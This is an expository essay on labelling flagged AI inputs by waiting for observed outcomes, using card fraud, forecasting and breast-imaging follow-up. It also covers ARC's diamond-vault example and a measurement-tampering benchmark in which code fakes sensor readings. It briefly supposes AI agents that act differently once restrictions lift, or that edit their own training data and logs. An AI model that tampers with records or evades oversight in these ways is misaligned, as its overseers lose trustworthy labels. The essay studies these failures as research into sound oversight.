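# Labelling flagged inputs by waiting for the observed outcome instead of asking a human

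## Flagged inputs and the two ways of labelling them

When an AI system cannot judge a case reliably, the operator can label it by observed outcome. Instead of asking a person for a verdict straight away, the operator waits and determines the right answer from what happens. Banks, forecasters and doctors have long worked this way. For example, a bank learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, and a doctor learns that a spot on a scan was a tumour when it grows. The method is most useful where people cannot judge the case themselves, and some AI safety researchers fear that such cases will become common as AI systems outgrow human understanding. It takes time, and it works only if somebody can find out what happened.

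Card payments are an everyday example of the problem. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a kind of system in which a statistical model estimates the probability that each authorised payment is fraudulent. The model learned from past payments and uses quantities such as the customer's average spending, the number of purchases in a day and the location of the last few. Until recently people made nearly all of those purchases themselves, but AI shopping agents, programs that choose and pay for goods on someone's behalf, have begun to make some of them. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports that in March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they described as Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework. By September six major banks were warning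 of new fraud risks from such agents, according to *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

Speed used to be a good sign of fraud, because no person can make hundreds of purchases in a few seconds. An authorised AI agent can, and nobody yet has a baseline for how a normal agent behaves, as FICO points out in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce*. FICO sells fraud-detection software, so it has an interest in making this point, but the point is hard to dispute. In *Agentic commerce is here*, Julie Fergerson (2026), who heads the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association, recalls trying a purchase through an AI interface. The retailer later told her that the order looked fraudulent because it seemed to come from a bot.

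Suppose a bank has also installed an alarm that goes off when a new payment differs too much from the ones its model learned from. Unlike a fraud alert, which means that the model's score is high, this alarm means that the score, high or low, may no longer measure anything. If the model gives an agent's payment a 4% chance of being fraudulent and the alarm goes off, the bank has no good reason to believe the 4%.

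### How a concept mapping stops applying

The alarm concerns what can be called a concept mapping, the learned link between a system's internal representation and a human concept such as "this payment is fraudulent". In its announcement *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, treats the link between an AI's model of the world and a human's as a central unsolved problem. The report itself, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), illustrates such a link with an AI that stores what is at every point in space. This AI has no entry for "the diamond is in the building", so a further rule must go through the points, find the diamond, and translate its coordinates into "inside", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

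The rule can also be much less transparent. In another of their illustrations, the answer depends on whether the 38th and 187th quantities in the AI's model are equal. This test gives the right answer only while those quantities keep the meanings the rule relies on, but it still returns an answer if their meanings change.

A fraud model also fails without an error message. Among human shoppers, some combination of speed, device and location was associated with theft, and the model learned to treat that combination as theft. When the shoppers change, the model still produces a number between 0 and 1. Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, tested purchases through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout and found approvals for orders that a competent fraud system should have declined. It attributed these approvals to the transactions lacking 34% of the data that fraud models typically use, according to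 The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*. The figure comes from a vendor's own test, so it deserves some caution. Fergerson's purchase was the opposite error, and a bank that faces both kinds cannot fix them by making its model uniformly stricter or more lenient.

A payment that sets off the alarm is a flagged input, meaning that the concept mapping may no longer be reliable on it. A thief with a stolen card, a criminal who has taken over somebody's shopping agent, or an honest customer with new software could trigger the alarm. The bank has to find out which it is, so that it can treat the customer properly and give the model a correct example to learn from. If the bank only discards flagged payments, the model will be just as unreliable on the next one.

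### A verdict now or an outcome later

The bank can ask an investigator, who opens the file, phones the cardholder and enters "genuine" or "fraudulent", as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe. This is a human label, a verdict a person gives before anyone knows the outcome. It arrives quickly, but investigators can check only a few alerts a day.

The bank can also wait for the outcome. An outcome label is a verdict that someone later reads from a record of what happened, which can be a sensor, a database, a document or a report. People may help produce outcome labels too. A cardholder who finds an unknown charge on her statement is giving her opinion, but she gives it after the charge has gone through and the bill has come. The two kinds of label differ in timing and evidence, and three established practices show how outcome labels work.

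A bank flags a card payment that it cannot confidently classify. It then waits to see whether the cardholder disputes the payment, using its file of disputes as the record. If enough days pass without a complaint (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give one month as an example), the bank counts the payment as genuine.

Forecasters face the same situation when they predict something with little precedent, such as whether a country's inflation will pass 10% next year. Nobody can tell whether the forecast is right when it is made, so they wait until the year ends and check it against a source specified in the question beforehand, such as the national statistics office's figure.

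In clinical follow-up, a radiologist or a scan-reading program finds a small spot on a lung and cannot determine whether it is harmless. The doctor orders a second scan some months later to see whether the spot has grown. The record is the second scan or, if a surgeon removes tissue, the pathologist's report on it.

### The diamond in the vault

In all three practices, a competent person could at least attempt a verdict on the first day. ARC's report discusses systems for which that may stop being possible, and its main example is now the standard one.

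Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. Its owners cannot work the machinery themselves and can only watch the room through a camera. The AI contains a predictor, which predicts what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions, given the footage so far. People judge samples of this predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would like.

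Some of the resulting plans are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are not. At the end of a plan that nobody can follow, the camera may show the diamond on its pedestal. The plan may have stopped a robber, or it may have replaced the diamond with a fake or interfered with the camera. The owners see the same picture in each case, and a human label can be wrong here for two reasons.

One problem with asking a human is that the person may be unable to follow what the system did. Christiano and colleagues show how easily this happens even between people of equal ability. Suppose a camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. Someone planning a theft thinks of three and uses one. An observer who studies the footage and the actions thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A more patient observer could check all hundred. But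 patience would not help if an AI corrupted the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent, using transistor physics that no human understands.

The other is that a good-looking result persuades the person. The SmartVault chooses plans by how its owners would judge the footage, so a plan that fools them scores as well as one that protects the diamond. A more powerful search will consider more plans of both kinds. This can happen even if the owners are careful and the system has no wish to deceive them, because the search rewards plans for how the result looks.

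Mistaken human labels also do harm beyond the cases they label. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the predictor has worked out. They want it to be a "direct translator", which converts the AI's picture of events into human terms. Training might instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two. Both say the diamond is there when it is on the pedestal and the camera shows it. If the diamond has gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator says it is gone and the human simulator says it is there. The two reporters do equally well in training if people label only easy cases and label them perfectly, but the human simulator does better if people make even a few mistakes, because it reproduces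 them.

Christiano and colleagues argue from a thought experiment and apply a deliberately severe standard, rejecting a method as soon as they can think of one plausible case that defeats it. They show that human labels can fail in this way, but not how often they do. They are also fairly hopeful about errors in the labels. They suggest, among other things, penalising only the answers that a person is confident are wrong, and training a second AI to point out how that person might be mistaken. They accept that people may then often decline to judge. That may be acceptable for training, but it leaves those flagged inputs without labels.

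Asking a human can work for card fraud because the cardholder usually knows whether she made the purchase. This check is weaker when a shopping agent places the order, since she may never have seen it. In *Chargebacks*, Mekkaoui asks how a card issuer can verify a purchase that no human consciously made.

Waiting avoids the problem when the missing fact can be observed later. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a fact latent for someone who cannot observe it directly, and they note that a latent fact may become observable. Their example is Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected the predicted position by one degree.

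A correct label does not guarantee that the AI learns the right lesson from it. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the training feedback is correct. An outcome label can therefore give the right answer for the flagged input without ensuring that the retrained model will handle the next unusual input correctly.

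### What happened, what the record shows and what people meant

The vault also shows why waiting for the outcome is less simple than it sounds. The camera's picture can differ from what happened to the diamond, and knowing what happened may not settle whether the diamond was safe in the sense its owners had in mind. The table gives some possible endings; the last two go beyond ARC's own examples.

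| What happened | What the camera shows | Is the diamond safe, as its owners meant it? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | The diamond | Yes |
| A robber takes it | An empty pedestal | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No |
| The diamond stays, but the camera breaks | Nothing | Yes |
| The AI welds the vault shut for ever with the diamond inside | The diamond | Open to argument |

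In the third ending the record is false, and waiting another year will not help if the owners spend the year looking at the same faked picture. They need a record that the trick did not reach, for instance a visit to the room. (Christiano and colleagues discuss adding more cameras and sensors, but are unwilling to depend on them.)

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into short computer programs, which make it easy to compare what happened with what was recorded. The vault is a list that starts with an object called Diamond in it. After several lines of code have acted on the list, the program measures the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber's code first replaces the functions that report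 the shine and the description, so that they always return the values for a diamond. It then removes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, so all three measurements come out right even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues know it is gone because they wrote the programs and can look in the list. They stress that nobody can simply look up the truth in the situation the programs stand for, because the difficult cases are the ones people do not understand. Labelling by outcome assumes that people will be able to observe the truth later in some of those cases.

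A record can also be false without any tampering. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather station whose jammed wind gauge always reads "no wind". Anyone who checks a forecast of strong wind against that gauge will mark the forecast wrong, even when the wind is strong. A reading from another station would correct the error.

Card disputes also produce false records. Some customers buy something, receive it, and dispute the charge anyway, which the industry calls friendly fraud. Mekkaoui writes that by the time the merchant hears of a dispute, the issuer has already classed the payment as fraudulent and refunded the customer. Training a model on this record teaches it to treat an ordinary purchase by the real cardholder as theft.

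The last ending in the table is difficult for a different reason. Everyone can agree that the vault is welded shut, that the diamond is inside, and that the camera shows it correctly, but the owners may still disagree about whether this is what they asked for. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and deal only with answers that are plainly wrong. Banks may not be able to do that. Suppose a shopping agent, acting within the permissions its user gave it, orders forty lamps instead of four. The order is genuine and accurately recorded, but the customer wants her money back. The Paypers reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. That may settle who pays for the lamps, but the bank must still decide whether to label the payment as fraud in its model's training data.

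## Which flagged cases can wait

A bank will lose customers if it holds every flagged payment until it knows the outcome, but if it never waits, it will go on training its model on guesses. For many routine cases, a short calculation is enough to decide whether to wait. The bank needs to estimate how much more reliable the late label is, what a mistake costs, and what each day of delay costs.

The easiest cases are those where the correct label becomes known while they are on hold. Suppose a company's AI agent asks the company's bank to pay a $5,000 invoice from a supplier the bank has never dealt with, and the request is flagged. The bank can hold the payment until the company next checks its accounts against its suppliers' records, which will show whether the invoice was real.

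### The waiting rule

Let e1 be the probability that a human label is wrong, e2 the probability that the outcome label is wrong, C the cost of an error and h the cost of holding the case for a day. If the bank acts on an investigator's verdict today, its expected cost is e1 × C. If it waits T days for the outcome, its expected cost is e2 × C from the errors that remain, plus h × T for the delay. Waiting is cheaper when

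e2 × C + h × T < e1 × C, or T < (e1 − e2) × C / h.

In a hypothetical example, the investigator is wrong about 20% of such invoices and the company's accounts are wrong about 2%. An error costs $5,000, and holding the payment costs $30 a day in late fees and staff time. The expected cost is $1,000 if the bank uses the investigator's verdict today, and $100 plus $30 for each day of waiting if it uses the outcome label. Waiting therefore costs less if the outcome is known in fewer than 30 days. The bank saves $300 if it waits 20 days and loses $450 if it waits 45.

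The human error rate matters only relative to the record's error rate. If the investigator were wrong 5% of the time instead of 20%, the bank could justify waiting only five days. Where friendly fraud is common, the dispute file may be no more accurate than the investigator, in which case the bank could not justify waiting at all.

The hardest number to find is e1. An investigator's success rate on ordinary payments is a poor guide, because people may not know how to judge flagged payments. The bank can estimate e1 by asking a human to label a sample of flagged cases, waiting for the outcomes anyway, and counting how often the labels and outcomes disagree.

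A real bank would also have to correct some simplifications in the formula. Paying a false invoice and refusing a real one seldom cost the same, so each kind of error needs its own probability and cost. The cost of delay may jump, for instance if a supplier cancels the contract on the eighth day. The bank also has to estimate the length of the wait, and the estimate is often poor. A correct label helps with later invoices too. If the bank thinks the better label is worth an extra $300 as training data, the break-even point moves from 30 days to 40.

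### When the case must go through before anyone can learn the answer

Card payments do not fit this pattern. A payment on hold never reaches the cardholder's statement, so the cardholder won't dispute it however long the bank waits. To get an outcome label from the dispute file, the bank has to let the payment through and accept the risk of fraud.

The expected cost of labelling a case by waiting is the probability of harm multiplied by the loss that can't be recovered. With a 5% chance of fraud and no recovery, the expected cost is $10 for a $200 payment and $500,000 for a $10 million payment. If the bank can usually recover $150 of the $200, the expected cost of labelling the smaller payment falls to $2.50.

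Losing an average of $10 per payment may be worthwhile for a bank that expects to see many thousands of purchases by shopping agents. At a 5% fraud rate, letting a hundred $200 payments through would have an expected cost of $1,000 and give the bank about five examples of fraud and 95 of honest use.

The 5% is itself uncertain, because the alarm means the bank shouldn't trust its model's estimate. Past flagged payments may give a rough rate, though a new kind of payment may not resemble them. When the probability is this unreliable, a limit on the possible loss is more useful than a better estimate of the probability. For small payments, a wrong estimate hardly matters because the bank can lose at most $200. For the $10 million payment, a true probability anywhere between 1% and 20% means an expected loss anywhere between $100,000 and $2 million.

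An average is a sensible guide for someone who will face the same choice many times, because gains can offset losses, but it can mislead when a single loss could end the business. Suppose a small bank would fail if it lost $10 million, and it earns $600,000 whenever it approves a payment of that size. If each approval carries a 5% chance of losing everything, it looks slightly profitable on average, but after 20 approvals the bank has only about a 36% chance of still being in business. The label from the failure would also be useless, because no bank would remain to retrain a model or refuse the next payment.

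It is safer to set a ceiling on the loss first, exclude every case that could exceed it, and use averages for the rest. In principle, averaging over all cases is right if C includes everything the bank would have earned and learned had it survived. But C then becomes huge and very uncertain, and the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

### Option value and irreversible choices

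Economists in the 1970s studied a similar choice about whether to develop wild land whose value nobody yet knew. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower an activity's net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat. This is because a developer who clears a forest can no longer act on what people later learn about it. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who is not risk-averse.

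OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest and two periods of time. The forest may hold something very valuable, such as useful genetic information. Preserving it for both periods is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for the first period and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, which I assume only for illustration, committing at the start to preserve the forest is worth 190 on average. An owner who waits to learn which case is true can preserve it in the good case and clear it in the bad one, which is worth 230 on average. The extra 40 comes entirely from choosing after learning the answer. In the OECD's own example, waiting is also better than clearing the forest at once.

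The calculation holds only if the owner learns something during the wait and the choice is still open at the end of it. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing when the ignorance cannot be resolved. It also describes a case where delay does damage. Governments might postpone costly action on climate change until the science improves, but if warming is real, it continues during the delay and some of it cannot be undone, so waiting commits them to something just as acting does.

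A flagged case can wait if waiting keeps the choice open and the bank will learn the outcome. A held invoice meets both conditions, because the money stays in the account and the accounts will later show whether the invoice is genuine. Holding a card payment also keeps the choice open, but a held payment brings no dispute, so holding it has no option value unless the bank can learn the answer in some other way. A suspicious login fails the first condition. If the bank leaves the session running to see whether the user is a thief, the user may copy the customer files in the meantime, and the bank can't undo that.

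Most choices are neither fully reversible nor fully final. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree and adds that delay often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes removes the chance to act. Estimates of the value of keeping a choice open vary widely. The OECD reports that for tropical forests in Costa Rica, this value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, the price of giving up a year's chance to learn was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay. An operator therefore has to work out the value for its own cases.

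### Hold, let through, or let through with limits

While the outcome is pending, the operator has to choose an interim action for the case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shopping agent orders ten laptops at $200 each. The chance of fraud is 5%, the bank can't recover anything from a thief, and holding the order costs $30 a day.

| Interim action | Expected cost | Largest fraud loss | Outcome label from disputes |
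|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the order for a week | $210 | None | None |
| Let the whole order through | $100 | $2,000 | For the whole order |
| Let one laptop through and decline the rest | $10, plus the goodwill of an honest customer who wanted ten | $200 | For one laptop |

Holding the order here costs twice as much as letting it through, and it produces no label unless the bank uses the week to reach the cardholder. Holding makes sense when the possible loss is much larger or when a quick answer is available.

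Limits reduce the loss while still letting the outcome supply a label. An operator can limit the amount involved, the number of actions per day or the accounts an agent may touch. It can also make more of a loss recoverable. For example, if an online marketplace holds the buyer's money for a month before paying the seller, it loses far less on a fraudulent sale discovered in that month, although honest sellers also wait longer to be paid.

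The drawback is that the label covers only what happened under the limit. An undisputed purchase of one laptop is weak evidence that an order for ten is legitimate, since a thief who expects the limit can start small. The same problem would arise with an AI agent that could tell when it was restricted and behaved differently once the restrictions were lifted. An operator can at least keep the loss from any surprise small by loosening the limits in small steps and waiting for outcomes at each one.

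### A medical rule for waiting: BI-RADS 3

Breast radiologists have had a written rule of this kind for decades. The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS, which gives each mammogram a numbered category and links most categories to a next step. Category 3, "probably benign", covers findings with a chance of cancer above 0% and up to 2% (ACR, *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form*, 2025). The patient comes back for another scan in six months. If the chance is above 2%, the finding belongs in category 4 or higher, and the doctor takes a tissue sample. The 2025 manual revised many terms but kept the overall structure of the categories (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, *BI-RADS v2025*, 2026).

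*BI-RADS 3* (Lee, Talati and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual schedule. The patient has follow-up scans 6, 12 and 24 months after the screening examination that first showed the finding. The radiologist can reclassify the finding as benign if it has stayed the same for 24 months, but recommends a biopsy if it grows or starts to look suspicious at any point.

There is unusually good evidence on how often these findings turn out to be cancer. In *Cancer Yield and Patterns of Follow-up for BI-RADS Category 3*, Berg, Berg and colleagues (2020) used records from 471 American facilities to follow 43,628 women who accepted surveillance after a probably benign finding. Over two years, doctors biopsied 4,894 of them and found 810 cancers, equal to 1.86% of all the women followed. They diagnosed 468 of the cancers (57.8%) at or before the six-month visit.

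By those figures, if every woman had had a biopsy at the start, doctors would have performed about 54 biopsies for each cancer they found. Because they waited for signs of change, they performed about six. Michaels (2016) likewise concludes that short-interval follow-up, used appropriately, spares many patients a biopsy without lowering the cancer detection rate.

A later and larger analysis of the same national database found an even lower yield. In *Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category*, Elezaby, Mao and colleagues counted 2,009 cancers among 220,672 patients after two years, or 0.91%. They looked at diagnostic mammograms generally, whereas Berg and colleagues studied women called back after screening, so the two rates describe different groups. Both rates are below the 2% ceiling, but both leave out women who had neither a biopsy nor two years of scans, some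 of whom may have had cancer.

Radiologists judge the delay safe for reasons besides the low probability of cancer. *Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020), a Radiological Society of North America press release about the study by Berg and colleagues, explains that category 3 is for a few specific kinds of finding. Any cancer among them is unlikely to spread before the next scan. That scan can reveal growth, and a biopsy is still possible afterwards. Waiting therefore provides information and, in most cases, keeps the treatment options open, which is also why waiting is valuable in the forest example.

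Waiting is not completely safe. Among the invasive cancers that doctors diagnosed within six months and checked for spread, 12% had reached the lymph nodes. The RSNA nevertheless states that the short delay does not make such spread more likely. Some of these cancers may have spread before the first scan, in which case an immediate biopsy would have found them sooner but not prevented the spread. We cannot tell from this figure alone whether the delay mattered, because it covers only women who waited. Berg and colleagues favour keeping the six-month visit, rather than waiting a year for the first follow-up, because a large share of the cancers were found by six months.

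Waiting also burdens healthy women. According to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, between 16.6% and 17.8% of women who have yearly mammograms for ten years will receive at least one recommendation for short-interval follow-up that proves unnecessary, depending on the type of mammogram. These women make extra visits, and some worry for months. The visits and the worry are both part of h in the waiting rule.

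Lee and colleagues insist that a radiologist should not put an indeterminate or worrying finding in category 3, and that the patient must have a full diagnostic work-up before anyone assigns the category. A six-month wait is acceptable because doctors have seen thousands of similar findings and know what usually becomes of them. A flagged input is close to the opposite, because the flag means that past cases may be a poor guide. An operator who wants to copy the radiologists would first have to investigate the flagged case enough to establish that the possible harm is small or slow.

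The cancer rate can also exceed the ceiling in patients who differ from those in the original studies. The RSNA cites preliminary results in which the rate was as high as 15% among women with a probably benign finding who had had breast cancer before. Elezaby and colleagues found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high for findings with calcifications, and nearly four times as high for patients over 70. By contrast, Shpanskaya, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found no cancers among young women with probably benign masses on ultrasound, and suggest that one six-month scan followed by ordinary clinical checks may be enough for women under 35. A "probably benign" label can therefore justify quite different waits, depending on the patient and the finding.

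Radiology clinics can use an audit to notice when the rule stops working. ACR (2025) added the outcomes of initial category 3 ("probably benign") assessments to the basic audit in its manual. A clinic that finds cancer in 5% of these cases will know that it has been asking the wrong patients to wait.

### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's report about the diamond in the vault, has asked when an entire AI system can learn from its mistakes as it goes along. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

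This is a strong assumption, because it requires that no AI system can do irreversible damage before the next round of training, whether by seizing resources or by corrupting the training process. Christiano makes it so that researchers can work on giving an AI system a good objective without also having to prevent sudden catastrophes. He does not claim that it is true of the world. He also likes that the assumption is about the problem people face rather than the AI system they have built, since this makes it harder to get a solution to work by quietly assuming a well-behaved system.

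If the assumption holds, unfamiliar inputs are much less worrying. Nobody has to foresee them all, because the system can train on the decisions that come up. When the inputs change, as they do when shopping agents replace human shoppers, the system performs badly until its operators gather labels for the new cases and retrain it. Because each mistake is small, this adjustment period does little harm.

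Christiano also gives the idea a mathematical form. Let T now stand for the number of decisions, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the most that any one decision can gain or lose. Let k be the delay before the system can use what it has learned: when it makes a decision, it has trained on everything up to k decisions earlier. The goal is that the system's total result should fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than some constant times

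ρ × k × √T.

Because the square root of T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps working. The argument compares the two systems one step at a time. The loss from a decision is how much worse things go if the system makes it and behaves perfectly from then on. This counts each mistake once, when it happens, and the total shortfall is the sum of these losses. For certain simple learning problems, mathematicians have proved that step-by-step training keeps such a sum within the square-root limit. The proofs don't cover neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

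For outcome labels, k matters most because a slower outcome makes it larger. Suppose a bank lets through ten flagged payments a day, each worth at most $200, and waits 30 days for disputes. Then k is 300, and the bank could lose $60,000 before the first label arrives. With the unknown constant set to one, the formula guarantees an average shortfall below $200 only once the number of decisions exceeds k squared, or 90,000. At ten payments a day, that takes almost 25 years. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a real fraud model would probably learn much faster. Still, even if every decision is small, a system can learn too slowly for the guarantee to be useful.

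ρ × k is a practical quantity to control because it is the total damage possible before retraining. It can be large even when each payment is small. If a criminal finds a weakness in the model and sends 300,000 payments of $200 within the month, the bank could lose $60 million while it waits for the first complaints. The bank can prevent this by limiting how many flagged payments await an outcome at once. With a limit of 100, it can lose at most $20,000 before it stops to see what happened.

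Christiano also acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. Until then, nobody can score the system on the true result, so it has to do as well as anyone could reasonably expect given what is known. Waiting can supply the missing facts only where the outcomes arrive in time for retraining.

### Harm in small steps

Christiano thinks a situation can be dangerous even when the stakes of each decision are low. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still cause great trouble there, because things could get steadily worse through a thousand steps that nobody understood, even if no single decision was a disaster.

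Outcome labels can miss harm that builds up slowly across many cases. Suppose shopping agents begin to favour shops that charge a dollar more than their competitors. Every order arrives, no customer bothers to dispute a dollar, and the bank correctly labels each payment as genuine. Together the customers lose a lot of money, but no individual payment's label records the loss. To find it, someone would have to think of comparing prices across millions of orders. People can keep a separate record of a slow outcome, such as the average price paid, only if they think of that outcome in advance.

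### Which deployments meet the assumption

Some everyday AI systems come close to the low-stakes setting. If a junk-mail filter moves messages to a folder, the user can usually find and correct its mistakes. A model that screens ordinary card purchases also comes close if the bank limits both the size of the payments and the number still awaiting an outcome. A single suggestion from a product recommender seldom does much harm, but years of suggestions can change what people buy or read, which is an example of Christiano's worry about small steps.

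AI that reads mammograms is a harder case. One missed cancer can kill a patient, and good results for other patients do not make up for it. The system as a whole can learn from outcomes, and scheduled follow-up catches many errors in time, because doctors have restricted which findings may wait. Without that restriction, the assumption that a flagged case can wait would fail for individual patients.

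The assumption can also hold for a model in one job and fail for the same model in another. If a coding assistant's changes stay in a separate copy of the program until engineers have tested them, the engineers can discard its mistakes. If the engineers let it delete the company's only copy of its customer records, a single command can do permanent damage. Likewise, the assumption can hold for a bank's agent that buys office supplies and fail for one that can send $10 million in an irreversible transfer, even if both run on the same model.

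In some deployments, flagged cases cannot wait for the observed outcome, however small the individual decisions look. A company that publishes the internal parameters of a powerful model cannot recall the copies if the model proves dangerous, so retraining its own copy will not undo the harm. Waiting is also unsuitable when an AI system can edit its own training data or the logs of its actions, because the operators may wait and retrain as planned but use labels that the system has already changed.

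## Defining the outcome before the wait begins

Once a bank has decided to wait on a flagged payment, it needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for what will count as the answer. Even a question as plain as "did the cardholder make this purchase?" needs one, because records often conflict. The cardholder may dispute the charge while the shop produces a receipt for delivery to her address, and her shopping agent's log may show that somebody approved the order. An employee who chooses between these records at that point already knows which answer each one supports.

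Deciding what counts as the outcome only after the records arrive can change a model's results a good deal. Suppose a bank checks its fraud model against 100 flagged payments. For 90 of them, the records agree with each other, and the model was right about 80 of those. For the other ten, the dispute file and the shop's evidence conflict. The model's accuracy is 90% if someone settles all ten in its favour and 80% if someone settles them all against it. This can happen without dishonesty, since a team that believes in its model will tend to find the records that agree with it more convincing.

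The criterion also determines what the model's probability means. A 4% chance that the cardholder will dispute a charge is a different claim from a 4% chance that a thief made it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them may get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the forecasts will be less informative.

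Deciding early also lets the bank save the evidence it will need. If it will need the shop's delivery receipt in four months, it has to ask for a copy before the shop deletes it.

### The parts of a criterion

A complete criterion specifies the event, the record that will show whether it happened, and the date when someone will check that record. It also specifies how to handle missing or contradictory records and who decides disputes. The table gives two invented examples, one for a $200 payment that a shopping agent made on 1 November 2026 and one for a forecast about a country's inflation.

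| Part | Flagged payment | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Somebody used the card, or the cardholder's shopping agent, without her permission. A mistake by the agent within its permissions is not fraud. | Consumer prices are more than 10.0% higher in December 2027 than in December 2026. |
| Record | The bank's dispute file, including the reason the cardholder gave. | The first figure for December 2027 that the national statistics office publishes. |
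| Date | 1 March 2027, 120 days after the payment. | The day of publication, and no later than 31 March 2028. |
| Missing record | No dispute by 1 March counts as genuine. If the shop refunded the payment or the customer closed her account before then, the case gets no label. | If the office has published nothing by 31 March, the International Monetary Fund's latest estimate decides. If the Fund has none, nobody's forecast counts. |
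| Contradictory records | If the shop proves delivery to the cardholder, or the agent's log shows that she approved the order, an investigator reviews the case. | Later revisions and other organisations' figures do not change the answer. |
| Who decides | A senior investigator who has not seen the model's score. If she cannot decide, the case gets no label. | A named economist who made no forecast on the question. |

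The agent ordered forty lamps instead of four, so the customer may deserve a refund. Under the first row, however, the bank will not train its model to treat the order as theft.

The forecast is about the statistics office's first figure, so that figure is correct by definition, even if the office later revises it. The dispute file, by contrast, is only evidence of whether somebody used the card without permission, and it can be wrong. Metaculus warns that question writers often leave it unclear whether a question is about what a source reports or about the underlying truth. If a source closes or becomes inadequate, Metaculus administrators try to find an equivalent, unless the question specifies otherwise.

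Metaculus' *Question writing* advises question writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. The platform also rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. A bank needs a similar limit, because waiting four months for an outcome saves no labour if the criterion eventually sends every flagged payment to an investigator.

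A bank can fix the criterion early and still correct its labels. Metaculus sometimes reverses a resolution when it finds a mistake, and it may clarify the wording of a question that has just opened. It requires stronger evidence from people who first complain about the wording after a question has closed, when they can see which reading would help them.

### What a card dispute measures

A card dispute records a complaint, which may not be about fraud. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, studied a year of chargebacks, the reversals that a card issuer can make after a dispute. Their data came from companies that together processed more than 20% of the value of American card purchases made without a PIN. The issuer must attach a reason code to each chargeback. Among Visa and Mastercard chargebacks, 53% carried a fraud code, meaning the cardholder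 reported the payment as unauthorised. The rest were for problems such as undelivered goods, poor quality, cancelled subscriptions and processing errors. A bank that counted every chargeback as fraud would mislabel nearly half of them, even if every cardholder told the truth.

The codes also differ between card networks. At American Express and Discover, 17% of chargebacks fell into a category that covers charges the cardholder doesn't recognise, compared with 0.3% at Visa and Mastercard. Hayashi and colleagues think some of these were fraud. A bank that reads only the fraud codes would therefore label similar complaints differently depending on the card network.

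The result of a dispute is no better as a record of fraud, because the process decides who pays. A merchant may accept a small chargeback because fighting it would cost more than the sale. When a thief used a counterfeit card in a shop that had made the required checks, network rules at the time often left the issuer with the loss, so no chargeback followed even though the payment was fraudulent. The criterion in the table therefore refers to the cardholder's stated reason and ignores who ended up paying.

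It is hard to find out how many of the stated reasons are false, because the reason codes don't show this and the available estimates come from businesses with money at stake. According to PaymentsJournal's *Understanding First-Party Fraud Chargebacks*, 62% of the financial institutions in one survey said that first-party fraud, another name for friendly fraud, made up less than 10% of their chargebacks. That figure is too vague for a bank to use to correct its labels. It would do better to have investigators examine a random sample of its own disputes.

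Many false disputes are honest mistakes. Mastercard's *First-party fraud* cites research in which 48% of consumers said they had disputed at least one charge that they later realised was legitimate. Unclear merchant names on statements are one cause. Mastercard also describes purchases made by someone in the cardholder's home without her knowledge. If a teenager buys a game with his mother's stored card, she is telling the truth when she says she did not authorise it. The event as defined in the table counts this as fraud because he had no permission. A bank that wants a model to catch professional thieves might prefer to exclude such cases, and it should decide whether to do so before the disputes arrive.

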